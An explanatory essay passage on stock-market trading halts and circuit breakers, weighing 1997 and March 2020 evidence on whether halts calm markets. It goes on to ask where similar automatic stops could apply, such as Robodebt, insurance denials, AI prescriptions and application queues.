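Pre-trade checks block some dangerous orders, while bands and halts limit the damage from those that get through. These rules can also work on a scale people could not manage. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that more than 28% of shares on the two main US exchanges had at least one pause in March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets, compared with 1.4% in January.

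### Whether halts calm a market

A trading halt gives people time to look for news and buyers time to arrive. It could also make a fall worse if traders rush to sell before trading stops, which economists call the magnet effect.

Exchanges introduced market-wide halts after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow fell 22.6% in one day. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1*, the halts were first triggered on 27 October 1997 and not again until 2020. In 1997, trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow fell 350 points. When trading resumed, the Dow quickly fell to 554 points below its previous close, triggering a second halt. This fits the magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt, but prices might have fallen just as far without one.

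The evidence from March 2020 is more favourable. The World Federation of Exchanges studied detailed trading data around that month's four market-wide halts and found that, on average, prices were more stable and selling pressure had eased after trading resumed. Traders also held back just before the halts rather than rushing to sell. But the federation represents the exchanges that run the system. Four halts in one month are also a small sample, and the study has no comparison with what would have happened without them. The results are reasonable evidence that halts need not cause panic, but weaker evidence of how much they help.

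Coordination between exchanges also matters, because if one stops while another stays open, traders can move to the open one. In *Market-wide circuit breakers*, the trading firm Optiver says the 2020 halts worked well but notes that no coordinated rules apply outside regular trading hours.

### Where other institutions could use automatic stops

Markets have three advantages that make these rules workable. Everyone can measure a price in the same way. Exchanges follow common rules, so one trigger can stop all of them. Most traders can wait 15 minutes without lasting harm.

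Some automated decisions come close to meeting these conditions. Australia's Robodebt scheme had a measurable result, the share of debts that were wrong, and one government department that could stop it. A rule could have paused all new debts if more than 10% of a monthly sample failed a check against pay records. The pause would have delayed some payments to the government but prevented further false debts. An insurer could also stop its software from denying claims when too many denials fail a check, and pay the claims in the meantime.

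The trigger for an automatic stop is hard to set. Suppose physicians check 20 AI prescriptions a week and stop the system after a single error. If the normal error rate is 0.5%, the system would stop about five times a year even if nothing unusual had happened. Waiting for two errors would avoid most of these false alarms but let a real fault continue for longer. Patients would also need another way to get treatment during a stop.

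Peer review has no equivalent of a share price because reviewers disagree about what a good paper is. AI companies have a similar problem with limits on development because they don't agree on how to measure what a model can do. In courts, a tenant can lose their home because of even a short delay.

Stopping new submissions also works differently from stopping trades. Sellers may change their minds during a 15-minute halt, but a person whose roof leaks still has a complaint a week later. If an office closes its website whenever the queue reaches a limit, the same people will return when it reopens. Those with AI agents can apply within seconds, while people filling in the form by hand may find it closed again. Choosing applications by lottery after a fixed deadline would remove the advantage of speed, provided each person could enter only once.
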